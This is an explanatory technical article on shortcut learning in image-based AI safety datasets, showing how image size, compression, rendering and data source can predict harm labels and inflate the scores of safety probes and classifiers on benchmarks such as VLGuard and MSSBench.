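# Shortcut learning in image-based safety datasets: how image size, rendering and source can give away the label

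## What a shortcut is and how a data source can give away a safety label

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to get the right answer from a feature that merely accompanies it in the data, rather than from what the answer should depend on. In AI safety, it affects datasets that pair images with written requests and label each pair harmful or harmless. Researchers use these datasets to train filters for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and to measure how well those models recognise danger. But the harmful and harmless images may come from different sources. For example, one source may have larger files than the other, or one may contain text drawn in a single font on a white background while the other contains photographs. A system can then score well by recognising each image's source, without recognising any harm.

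### Classifiers, probes and the model's own judgement

The most direct system of this kind is a classifier that takes an image and a request and returns a label. Guard models, which screen requests to an AI system, work this way. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can learn to rely on any feature that separates the two classes, even one unrelated to harm.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the activations of a frozen model. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes an input, and a frozen model is one whose own weights stay fixed. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a probe's score for an input x as s(x) = w·h(x) + b, where h(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer and position. Training sets only the weights w and the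 offset b. On the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the paper's probe added only 0.234 milliseconds per request, compared with 95.82 milliseconds for a separate safety check by the same model. Some probes are prompt-blind, meaning they have access to the image's representation but not to the user's request.

Another option is to ask the vision-language model itself, without any training, and read its label or refusal as a safety judgement. Because the model has not been fitted to the dataset, a quirk of the dataset can affect the score only if the model already responds to it. However, the model's outputs can be inconsistent. In an example from *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026), a user asks for the best camera settings for moving trains, once with a photograph taken from above a rail yard and once with one taken on the track. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, gave a probability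 of "unsafe" of 8.5% for the yard and 26.9% for the track. It ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe, since both values were below 50%. When it received the track photograph and the question with no safety instruction, it gave camera settings and did not mention the track.

The standard measure of ordering is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect separation, and anything below 0.5 means the harmful items tend to score lower. AUROC ignores the threshold at which a score turns into a label, so Qwen3.5-2B's pair of train scenes counts as a success. A model with a good AUROC can still give written answers that are much less useful as warnings. On 150 pairs of a safe and an unsafe scene, Barrios and Barrios found that the model's scores ordered 92% of the pairs correctly, while its answers flagged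 a risk in 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones. The scores and the answers came from different prompts, so the size of that gap is not a clean measurement.

### Where the idea of a shortcut comes from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) used the term "shortcut learning" for several failures that researchers had described separately, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Its toy example is a network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new images with the same arrangement but drops to random guessing when location no longer corresponds to shape. At least three rules fit the training data, since the images can be classified by shape, by location, or by the number of white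 pixels (the moons are smaller). Nothing in the data shows that the experimenter intended shape, and all three rules would also fit a test set drawn in the same way.

Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the decision rule a system has learned, and "shortcut opportunity" for the property of the data that makes the rule work. In work on safety datasets, "shortcut" mostly means the property itself, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not what the label is meant to record.

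Whatever terms are used, it helps to distinguish a property of the dataset from a rule the model learns. Showing that a cue exists in a dataset, that a given model uses it, and that removing it changes the result each requires different evidence. A cue can be strong in the data and have no effect on a model that never learned to follow it.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a case similar to the situation in safety datasets. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data. It had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, the classifier could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital alone.

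### How recognisable a source is

That case depends on the hospital being easy to recognise. Image datasets are recognisable too, as Torralba and Efros showed in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular object-recognition datasets and trained a linear classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, where chance is 8%, and accuracy was still rising as they added data. Differences in subject matter, such as some datasets having more streets and others more landscapes, don't fully explain this, because the classifier still reached 61%, where chance is 20%, when they cropped the pictures from five datasets to cars alone. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, ImageNet tended to include racing cars, and the cars in LabelMe were often partly hidden.

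These habits hurt performance across datasets. Car classifiers averaged 53.4% on Torralba and Efros's precision measure when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 27.5% when tested on the others. One cause they list, negative set bias, deserves attention in safety work. A dataset defines its subject partly by its negative examples, the pictures of everything else, and these are always a small and peculiar sample. Torralba and Efros trained detectors on one dataset, then added negatives from all six datasets they were studying. Performance fell by about 20% for three of the datasets. The harmless images in a safety dataset are its negative set. If they are all of one kind, a classifier may learn to pass that kind and flag whatever looks different.

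Larger and more varied collections have not made the game harder. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with three web-scale collections, using a million training images from each. A modern network identified the source of unseen images with 84.7% accuracy, against a chance level of 33.3%, and even a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, they drew several "datasets" at random from a single collection. The network could then succeed only by memorising individual images, which became intractable as the number of images grew. So the real collections differ in ways that carry over to new images.

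In another experiment, Liu and He trained a model on the pooled images without source labels, froze it, and fitted a single linear layer to predict which collection each image came from. This layer, in effect a linear probe, reached about 78% accuracy. The model's representation therefore contained easily readable information about the source, even though nobody had trained it to.

### From source to label

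A source confound is a dataset fault in which harmful and harmless items come from different collections or tools, so the source predicts the label. Label leakage is a wider term for cases where any property of the data other than the intended content reveals the label. A source confound is one cause of leakage, but a file name or a duplicated picture can also leak the label.

Merging datasets can easily create a source confound. Barrios and Barrios combined MOSSBench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests too readily, with SIUO, a set of cases in which a harmless image and a harmless request are unsafe together. MOSSBench contributed 300 safe and 244 unsafe items. All 167 SIUO items were unsafe, so recognising that an item came from SIUO was enough to know its label. A classifier trained on the merged set could have used this to score higher. A source confound can also lower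 scores, as it mostly did for the fourteen open models that Barrios and Barrios tested, which had not been trained on the merged set. This happened because thirteen of them rated the unsafe SIUO items as safer than the unsafe MOSSBench ones. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.819 on MOSSBench alone and 0.719 on the merged set.

Suppose a dataset has 500 safe images, all from source A, and 500 unsafe images, all from source B. Large images make up 10% of those from source A and 70% of those from source B.

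| Invented dataset | Large images | Small images |
|---|---|---|
| 500 safe, source A | 50 | 450 |
| 500 unsafe, source B | 350 | 150 |

The rule "large means unsafe" correctly labels the 350 large unsafe images and the 450 small safe ones, or 80% of the 1,000 images. The AUROC of size as a score is also 0.80, if ties count half. In a second dataset of 1,000 images, 40% of the images in each class are large, so the accidental link between size and label is gone. The same rule correctly labels 200 unsafe images and 300 safe ones there, which is 50%, no better than a coin toss. Barrios and Barrios found a rule of this kind that correctly labels 82.3% of the cases in the MSSBench chat benchmark.

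The size rule's 80% accuracy shows that the cue exists, but it is not evidence that a model with the same score uses it, because the model may be right about a different 800 images. The 200 images on which the rule fails, 50 large safe ones and 150 small unsafe ones, are a better test. A model that relied only on size would get all of them wrong, while a model that ignored size should be about as accurate on them as on other images with the same label.

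Size is also only a proxy for the source. A classifier that could recognise source B by any other sign would score 100% on the invented dataset, even if someone rescaled every picture to the same dimensions. This is why researchers are interested in matched controls, which are harmless items built to share the harmful items' incidental properties, and in distribution audits, which test whether such properties predict the label.

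### Why held-out data does not settle it

Researchers normally guard against inflated results by testing a system on data it has not seen. Out-of-fold scoring does this without setting aside a separate test set. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a classifier on four and scores the fifth, then rotates until every item has a score from a classifier that did not train on it. Barrios and Barrios used this method to score their file-only reader, a classifier given only properties of the image file, such as width, height, byte size and format. They put cases that share an image or belong to the same pair into the same part.

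In the MSSBench chat data, every photograph appears with more than one request and always has the same label. When Zhang and colleagues split the data into training and test sets by the wording of the request, 702 of the 1,200 records (58.5%) had a photograph that appeared in both sets. A lookup table of file lengths in bytes then recovered the held-out labels perfectly, because identifying the file was enough to know its label. An image-disjoint split prevents this by keeping each image in only one of the two sets. With the threshold set to allow about 5% false alarms, their probe on Qwen3-VL-8B caught 88.0% of the unsafe cases under the split by wording and 29.9% under the image-disjoint split.

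An image-disjoint split stops a model from benefiting from memorised photographs, but it doesn't remove a source confound. New images from source A would still be mostly small and always safe, so the size rule in the invented example would still score 80%. The shortcut also worked on new test images of the stars and moons, which repeated the arrangement of the training set.

### File, style and scene

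Whether a successful classifier has exploited an artefact depends on which properties of the image it used. The most superficial are those of the file and its rendering: dimensions, compression and format, or the font, layout and canvas (the full pixel area, blank background included) when software has drawn text as an image. These come from the tool that made or saved the image. Some of them never reach a vision-language model, because it receives decoded pixels and not the file. It has no access to the byte count, for example, though heavy compression leaves traces in the pixels such as blockiness and noise.

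A source's visual style survives resizing and recompression, and simple measurements can miss it. Much of this style falls under the older term *capture bias*, which *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) traces to the device and to the collector's preferences in viewpoint and lighting. Caltech-101, for example, shows cars from the side. Barrios and Barrios tested classifiers on small thumbnails and on statistics such as sharpness and colourfulness, and noted that these would not capture the photographic style that a deep image encoder might pick up.

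The depicted scene can be good evidence of harm. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to serve a dish, with a photograph that shows either fresh or spoiled food. A classifier that flags the spoiled food without reading the request is using relevant evidence, but it will be wrong when the user only wants the spoiled dish described. That error comes from ignoring the request, and it needs a different fix from a size cue.

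Style and scene are hard to separate because collections differ partly in what they depict. Liu and He found that a network trained only to identify which dataset an image came from learned features that were also useful for recognising objects. The two tasks evidently use some of the same information.

A high score from an image-only system is therefore hard to interpret. VSCBench and MSSBench chat are two benchmarks that pair a safe and an unsafe photograph with the same request. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear classifier on coarse colour statistics did little better than chance on them, with AUROCs of 0.593 and 0.586, while probes that saw the image but not the request reached 0.876 to 0.899 on unseen images. They count this as a shortcut because the benchmarks were meant to test the combination of scene and request, and the probes succeed without the request. On the narrower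 definition, it is a shortcut only if the probes use something other than the danger in the picture. Since the request is the same for both photographs, the picture is supposed to decide the label, and a probe that detected the hazard would succeed for a legitimate reason. If the safe and unsafe images come from different collections, a probe could also succeed by detecting the source, which would not be legitimate, and the AUROC alone does not show which of the two it detected.

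## How size, compression and source reach a model's internal representation

A vision-language model receives decoded pixels, not the file, so a property of the file can affect a probe only if it affects the pixels or how the model divides them. A preprocessor first fits the image to a size the model accepts. A vision encoder then cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each one. A small connecting network turns these lists into visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the words of the request.

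### Four ways to fit an image to a model

The simplest preprocessor resizes every image to the same square, which for Google's open model Gemma 3 is 896 by 896 pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the model's encoder cuts this square into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring ones until 256 visual tokens remain. Every image gets 256 tokens whatever its original size, but resampling, the calculation of new pixels from old ones, still leaves traces of that size. A picture 300 pixels wide looks soft when enlarged to 896, because enlarging adds no detail, while one 3,000 pixels wide stays sharp when shrunk. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and any visible blocks grow or shrink with the picture.

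Squeezing a wide picture into a square also distorts it. Letterboxing avoids this by padding the image, but the bars reveal its original shape. If one photograph measures 640 by 480 pixels and another 1,600 by 1,200, both become 1,024 by 768 on a canvas of 1,024 by 1,024, with 128-pixel bars above and below. They now have the same token count and bars, but the first is blurrier because it was enlarged while the second was shrunk. Such differences in sharpness can also remain in the MSSBench chat images, which Barrios and Barrios letterboxed to this canvas to remove the size cue.

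Tiling cuts a large image into several squares of fixed size. In the open InternVL models, as Zhao, Dang and colleagues describe in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the preprocessor chooses a grid of at most twelve tiles by matching the image's aspect ratio, and considers area only to break ties. It then resizes the image to fit the grid and cuts it into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels. Each tile becomes 256 tokens, so the token count depends mostly on the image's shape. When Zhao and colleagues raised the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the number of tiles stayed the same for 70.2% of their questions. Some tiling models, such as the one in *Qianfan-VL* (2025), add a thumbnail of the whole image, which carries the same resampling traces as an image resized to a fixed square.

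Native-resolution encoding keeps the image at or near its own size and lets the number of tokens vary. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid unnecessary scaling and distortion. This encoding also makes image size much easier to recover. Over the same range of image sizes, Zhao and colleagues found that the Qwen models' token counts grew by a factor of 34 to 88.

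| Method | What sets the token count | Traces that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed square | The model | Resampling blur, distorted shapes, compression marks |
| Letterboxing | The canvas | Padding bars, resampling blur, compression marks |
| Tiling | Mostly the image's shape | Tile layout, resampling blur, compression marks |
| Native resolution | The image's pixel count | Token count, position codes, compression marks near their original scale |

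Commercial services mix these methods. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, checked each service's rules against the token counts it reported. Recent Claude models shrink an image only when its long side exceeds 2,576 pixels or it needs more than 4,784 tokens, so size differences survive below those limits and mostly disappear above them. Gemini's default setting turns any 4:3 image into a grid of 38 by 28 tokens, whatever its size. Even so, Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters 0.06 of a token tall on a canvas 8,000 pixels wide, compared with 0.15 on one 1,024 pixels wide. Each token of the larger image apparently carries more detail, so the two inputs are not equivalent despite their equal token counts.

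### Token arithmetic in Qwen3-VL-8B

Qwen3-VL-8B, the open model in several of the safety experiments, uses native-resolution encoding. Its patches are 16 pixels a side, and the connecting network merges each block of two by two patches into one token. One token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels. For an image of height H and width W, *VTCBench* (2025) gives the formula

tokens = (H × W) / (16 × 16 × 4) = (H × W) / 1,024.

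| Canvas | Token grid | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 8 × 8 | 64 |
| 512 × 512 | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| 1,536 × 1,536 | 48 × 48 | 2,304 |

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts and also finds that this model refuses more requests when the attached blank canvas is larger. By the model's own count, the three canvases added 66, 258 and 2,306 tokens. The two extra tokens in each case probably come from the markers around the image. *Mind the Spike* (2026) reports matching figures for Qwen3-VL at other sizes, with 144 tokens at 384 pixels a side and 576 at 768.

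When a side is not a multiple of 32, the preprocessor has to adjust it, so even a native-resolution model may resample an image slightly. Vohra and Xu list a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels that reaches the later Qwen3.8-27B as 4,000 by 3,008, which gives 11,750 tokens (125 by 94). The token count for the same image also differs between model families. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 256 tokens in Gemma 3, 784 in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in Qwen2.5-VL, whose tokens each cover 28 by 28 pixels.

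A linear probe that reads the activations at one position cannot read the token count directly. One indirect route is through the model's position codes, which mark where each patch lies. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes two kinds in the encoder. One represents how many rows and columns separate two patches. The other is a stored map of positions that the model stretches over the grid, so neighbouring patches have more similar codes in a large image than in a small one. Attention, which passes information between positions, can then carry information from all the image's tokens to the words that follow it.

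Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the activations of the language model's first three layers. According to the technical report, this preserves information "ranging from low- to high-level representations". Fine texture, including marks of compression or blur, could therefore reach the language model even if the encoder's last layers suppressed it, though the report does not test for such marks.

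### Camera and compression traces in frozen encoders

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 encoders retain these marks, without changing the encoders' weights. Of these, 11 had learned from labelled images (supervised), 12 from images without labels (self-supervised), and 24 by matching images to captions (contrastive vision-language encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP). Vision-language models often use contrastive encoders. Gemma 3 uses SigLIP, and Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP-2.

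The researchers varied four processing parameters on two standard photograph collections, ImageNet and iNaturalist:

- JPEG compression, with three quality levels and two ways of storing colour, which makes six classes
- sharpening, at three strengths
- resizing, to half, original or double width and height
- interpolation, the formula for calculating new pixels, with four choices

They processed each training image with a randomly chosen value of one processing parameter and trained a linear classifier to recover that value from the encoder's output. The value was unrelated to the image's content, so the classifier could beat chance on new images only by detecting the processing. On ImageNet, the better contrastive encoders exceeded 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing, where chance is 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Many supervised ConvNeXt encoders also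 did well, while self-supervised encoders generally did worst. Interpolation was the hardest to detect for all three types of encoder, but the best contrastive and supervised encoders were still well above the 25% chance level.

Most of the encoders rescaled every image and cropped it to a fixed size during preprocessing, but the classifiers could still detect whether the image had been halved or doubled in size beforehand. Giving all images in a safety dataset the same final dimensions, as the fixed-square method does, would therefore not necessarily hide their original sizes.

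Ramos and colleagues also tested eight properties fixed when the photograph was taken, including the camera's maker and model, exposure, aperture and focal length. They collected 356,459 Flickr photographs and put no photographer in both the training and test data. Since people may use different cameras for different subjects, they masked the central 95% of each picture to hide most of its content. With every contrastive encoder, a linear classifier could still identify the maker with more than 20% accuracy (chance was 11%), and with some it exceeded 30%. Accuracy was below 20% for some supervised encoders and did not exceed 30% for any self-supervised one. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that the subject of a photograph gives some information about the camera.

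The next experiment tested whether the traces interfere with object recognition. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled each test image by the training images most similar to it in the encoder's output. When all the training images had one processing setting and the test image had another, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images shared one setting. Random settings gave a similar result. Accuracy changed much more when the setting was tied to the label. It rose when only images of the correct class shared the test image's setting and fell when only images of the wrong classes did. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and contrastive encoders were the most sensitive.

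This resembles a safety dataset with a source confound. If all the harmful images come from one source and share its compression, any new image from that source, harmful or harmless, looks more similar to them than its content warrants. Ramos and colleagues made the correlation perfect and chose a separate training set for each test image, so their experiment shows an extreme case. Weaker imbalances occur in practice, for instance in datasets for detecting AI-generated images, where real and generated images can differ in compression.

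A test on real photographs gave similar evidence. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each encoder to match a given photograph to the other one of the same subject. Every encoder did worse when the incorrect candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder was nearly perfect when they came from the other type of camera but fell below 85% when they came from the same type.

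Training can weaken the traces. When Ramos and colleagues trained a contrastive encoder on pictures with randomly altered colour and blur, it retained much less information about processing. This helps explain why self-supervised encoders, whose training relies on such alterations, did worse at the recovery task. But the alterations don't explain every difference, since some SigLIP encoders trained without heavy alterations retain less information about compression than other contrastive encoders. The 47 encoders did not include Qwen3-VL's, which had further training at varying resolutions, so the percentages do not apply to probes on that model.

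### What identifies a dataset

Liu and He's classifier correctly identified the source of 84.7% of images, and it could have relied on traces like these. The three sources were Flickr photographs (YFCC), captioned pictures from the web (CC) and images from the web archive Common Crawl (DataComp). Twenty machine-learning researchers who tried the same task averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. To check for low-level cues, Liu and He degraded all the images and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell to 78.1% with strong blur, 75.1% with heavy noise and 78.4% when images were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They concluded that low-level signatures were not the main reason for the classifier's accuracy.

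Their other combinations suggest that datasets with a common origin are harder to tell apart. They tried all twenty groups of three from six datasets, and accuracy fell below 80% only in the four groups that contained both DataComp and LAION, which come from Common Crawl.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) then asked which properties of an image are enough to identify the dataset it came from. They reduced the images from the same three sources to one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on each version.

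| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Images rebuilt from a compact code | 77.4% |
| Object outlines | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth | 73.1% |
| Map of object categories | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

The caption result is good evidence that the datasets differ in subject matter, because a caption contains no blur or compression. Average colour also helped distinguish the datasets, largely because the Flickr images were darker. The rebuilt images were meant to lack most low-level signatures, but accuracy fell by only 4.6 percentage points, so Zeng and colleagues judged these signatures less important than content.

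A later study, *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026), disputes that reading. It points out that the three sources differ in their original image sizes, and that blur and noise do not necessarily remove the traces of resizing. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three classifiers on images resized to 224 by 224 pixels, then tested them on artificial textures. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640, a size typical of CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. Since the textures had no subject matter, this is good evidence that the classifiers used traces of size.

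Their other tests are harder to interpret. When they shrank every image to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, but shrinking also destroys real detail. In another test, they shrank each image, enlarged it again and subtracted the original. Classifiers given only the difference scored 88–89%, better than on the full images. But the difference also contains fine detail, such as the edges of objects, so it isn't purely a resizing artefact.

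Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the images without dataset labels, using the output of DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. The groups matched the three sources only 47% of the time, and they concluded that the sources differ much less in content than earlier work implied. But grouping follows the largest differences among images, which may not be the ones that separate the sources. Captions alone had also been enough to identify the source 63.8% of the time. The evidence supports a role for both content and size but doesn't show how much each contributes.

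In an experiment close to the situation of a safety probe, they enlarged DataComp images with software that adds detail but leaves the subject unchanged, then tried to separate the originals from the enlarged copies. Grouping the frozen DINOv2 outputs without labels gave 50.0% accuracy, which is chance, while a linear layer trained on the same outputs reached 76.6%. The trained classifier could therefore detect a trace of the enlargement that was too weak to affect the grouping.

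### From available information to a probe's score

A safety probe is trained to predict harm, and its training data determine whether a trace of size or compression is useful for that. Let x′ be a copy of image x that differs only in compression. The probe's score s then changes by

s(x′) − s(x) = w·(h(x′) − h(x)).

If a classifier can recover the compression setting from a model's activations, then h(x) for an image and h(x′) for its recompressed copy differ consistently. The safety probe's score won't change if that difference has no net effect under its weights w. If the harmful training images were more heavily compressed, training could produce weights that respond to compression, but the depicted scene might be an easier signal to learn. Comparing the probe's scores for x and x′ directly tests whether it responds to compression. Changing the image size is a less clean test because shrinking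 an image can also hide the hazard.

Zhang and colleagues tested a Qwen3-VL-8B probe on MSSBench chat. The probe read layer 4, which is close to the layers that receive the extra encoder features, so it may well have had access to traces of size and compression. Its AUROC of 0.899 on unseen photographs does not show whether it used them. Testing this would require altered copies of the same pictures or a dataset in which the incidental properties no longer predict the label.

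## Pixel statistics as a label cue in VLGuard, MMSafeAware and MOSSBench

In MSSBench chat, image size alone often predicts the label: the rule "longest side above 640 pixels means unsafe" is right 82.3% of the time. Colour may also give away labels in some other datasets. Zhang and colleagues looked for a colour cue in five datasets before running any vision-language model on them. Barrios and Barrios audited three of the five, MSSBench chat, VSCBench and MOSSBench, for cues in the image files. The other two are VLGuard, used to train models to refuse harmful requests about images, and MMSafeAware, a benchmark of how well models recognise unsafe image-text inputs.

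### A classifier with access only to colour

The classifier works from pixel statistics. It divides each image into a grid and summarises the colour in each cell. The paper does not give the grid size, but a four-by-four grid with average red, green and blue values for each cell would reduce every image to 48 numbers. The classifier then normalises these numbers. The released code apparently does this separately for each image and colour channel, which would remove most differences in overall brightness or tint and leave the layout of light and colour.

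A linear classifier then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. For example, if the unsafe images were mostly posters with pale borders and the safe ones were landscapes with dark ground, a positive weight on pale lower corners would separate them. Zhang and colleagues scored the images out of fold and computed the AUROC. In the table, a record is one image with one request.

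| Dataset | Records | Distinct images | AUROC from colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSafeAware | 1,452 | 445 | 1.0000 |
| VLGuard | 1,558 | 999 | 0.9890 |
| MOSSBench type 2 | 76 | 76 | 0.8947 |
| VSCBench | 1,788 | 1,751 | 0.5929 |
| MSSBench chat | 1,200 | 578 | 0.5861 |

The MOSSBench figure comes from only 76 records. If half are safe and half unsafe, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.97, which is wide but well above chance.

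The two highest figures have a different problem. VLGuard's test set has 558 safe images, each with one safe and one unsafe request, and 442 unsafe images with one request each, which makes 558 safe records and 1,000 unsafe ones. A rule that uses only the image can at best pick out the 442 unsafe images. It can't separate the other 558 unsafe records from the safe ones, because both use the same images. Its AUROC is therefore at most 0.442 + 0.558/2 = 0.721, the ceiling that Zhang and colleagues report for image-only rules.

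The colour classifier's 0.9890 is far above this ceiling, so it must come from different labels or only some of the records. The classifier may have separated safe images from unsafe ones regardless of the request, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. A few MMSafeAware images appear with both labels, which puts the ceiling there at 0.999, so the perfect score on that dataset can't come from the same labels and records either.

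MMSafeAware also repeats its images often, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they kept all records of the same image in one fold. If they didn't, the classifier was tested on some of the images it was trained on, and the score of 1.0000 may overstate how well colour predicts the label of new images. They trained no probe on VLGuard or MMSafeAware, so the result is evidence that a colour cue exists in these datasets, but not that any safety model uses it.

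### Where the images came from

The way VLGuard was built may explain this. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), Zong, Bohdal and colleagues took the images from five existing collections: Privacy Alert, Hateful Memes, Harmful Political Memes, the Harmful Object Dataset and Bad Ads. They then used GPT-4's vision model, with the same prompt for every image, to write one request for each harmful image and two for each harmless image, one safe and one unsafe.

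Memes, advertisements and ordinary photographs can look different even on a coarse colour grid. If most of the harmful images came from one or two of the five collections, the look of those collections would predict the label. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues report a figure only for the whole dataset, not for each source. Comparing harmful and harmless images within a single collection would test it. If the source is the cause, the AUROC should fall towards 0.5.

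The same cue may exist in VLGuard's training set, because its 977 harmful and 1,023 safe images come from the same five collections as the test images. Zhang and colleagues probably did not check the training images, because their record counts match the test set.

The cause is even less certain for MMSafeAware and MOSSBench. Zhang and colleagues describe the MOSSBench result as a shift in the pixel distribution and do not trace either benchmark's images to the collections they came from. A difference in image sources between the classes could produce such a shift, but so could a real difference in subject matter, such as more indoor scenes in one class.

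MSSBench chat, by contrast, has a documented source confound. According to Barrios and Barrios, its safe images are photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, while its builders retrieved the unsafe ones from the web. Yet the colour classifier's AUROC there was only 0.5861, so a near-chance result on a colour test doesn't rule out a source confound.

### Why the two audits gave different results

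Barrios and Barrios found leakage through image files only in MSSBench chat, while Zhang and colleagues concluded that all five of their datasets have an image-side shortcut. The two audits measured different properties. Zhang and colleagues used a linear classifier, which needs the same number of inputs for every image, so their colour grid has the same number of cells whatever the image's size. The grid therefore doesn't record width, height or byte count, and averaging over each cell removes most of the fine texture left by compression or resizing. The file-only reader used by Barrios and Barrios, by contrast, has no access to colour.

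| Benchmark | Colour grid | File-only reader |
|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | AUROC 0.586 | AUROC 0.879 |
| VSCBench | AUROC 0.593 | 53.2% accuracy |
| MOSSBench | AUROC 0.895, on 76 records | AUROC 0.601, merged with SIUO |

The MSSBench chat results are compatible because the benchmark's two image sources differ much more in file properties than in colour layout. Both audits found little sign of a label cue in VSCBench, although Barrios and Barrios used 1,500 cases and left out a category of pornographic images that are unsafe in any context.

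The MOSSBench results come from different parts of the benchmark. Barrios and Barrios merged 544 items with SIUO. Zhang and colleagues' colour result of 0.8947 covers only 76 records, a small part of MOSSBench. They also found 198 MOSSBench photographs that each appear with one harmless and one harmful request, so a colour classifier can only score 0.5 on them. Barrios and Barrios saw a similar contrast when they divided the merged set into groups of related items. Their file-only reader had an AUROC of 0.723 on groups with only one label and 0.520 on groups with both.

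Their conclusions also differ because Zhang and colleagues count any probe that succeeds without seeing the prompt as evidence of a shortcut. VSCBench meets this criterion even though its colour and file cues are weak.

### How much the image determines the label

Zhang and colleagues used conditional entropy to measure how much uncertainty about the label remains for someone who knows which image a record contains. With Y for the label and I for the image, the formula is

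H(Y | I) = Σ (nᵢ / N) × h(pᵢ), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here nᵢ is the number of records with image i, N is the total number of records, and pᵢ is the share of image i's records that are unsafe. The function h is 0 when all of an image's records have the same label (taking 0 × log₂ 0 as 0) and has a maximum of 1 bit when half are unsafe.

Suppose a dataset has two images and four records. A photograph of thin ice appears with two unsafe questions, one about skating on it and one about fishing there. A photograph of a kitchen knife appears with a safe question about chopping onions and an unsafe one about threatening a neighbour. The entropy of the label given the image is (2/4 × 0) + (2/4 × 1) = 0.5 bits.

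If someone deletes the question about the neighbour, the knife image appears only once, and both its contribution and the entropy of the whole dataset fall to zero. An image that occurs once always contributes zero, because a single record can have only one label. Low entropy can therefore mean either that images determine the labels or that the dataset rarely repeats an image.

VSCBench and MSSBench chat both have an entropy of 0.00 bits. In VSCBench, only 29 of the 1,751 images appear with more than one request, and an image with a single request can have only one label. In MSSBench chat, all 578 images appear with several requests, but none changes its label because each of the benchmark's 300 cases pairs a safe image and an unsafe image with two wordings of the same request. VLGuard has an entropy of 0.716 bits because safe images account for 1,116 of its 1,558 records (a fraction of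 0.716), and each safe image has one safe and one unsafe request.

The problem also arises with requests. In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues describe the labels of VLGuard and MMSafeAware as a function of the request. But MMSafeAware has 1,421 distinct requests in 1,452 records, so almost every request appears only once and would have a single label regardless of its content.

When the image determines the label, a high score does not show that a probe uses the request. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the request mattered by training two versions of a probe, one on activations from the real request and one on activations from a placeholder. They compared the two versions across two models, two benchmarks and four layers. On unseen images, the real request gave no improvement in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the largest gain in AUROC was 0.0167. The models may well have represented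 the requests, but on these benchmarks the requests helped little, if at all, to predict the labels.

### Repeated photographs in training and test data

Splitting MSSBench chat by the wording of the request puts many photographs in both the training and the test data. Zhang and colleagues used about 60% of the data for training, 20% for setting the threshold and 20% for testing. If a photograph has two requests, the two requests fall in different parts with probability 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.56, which is close to the measured overlap of 58.5%. In VSCBench, which rarely repeats an image, the overlap was 2.0%.

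The lookup table of file lengths recovered every held-out label because each of the 578 image files in MSSBench chat has a different length in bytes, so the length identifies the file. Giving the images equal dimensions did not remove this cue. After Zhang and colleagues re-encoded all the images at 448 by 448 pixels, there were still 577 different lengths, and the table was still 99.83% accurate.

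They write in their supplement that these folds share no image. That cannot be right for a lookup table, which has no entry for a photograph that has not been added to it, so it would also be useless on new photographs, unlike the 640-pixel rule.

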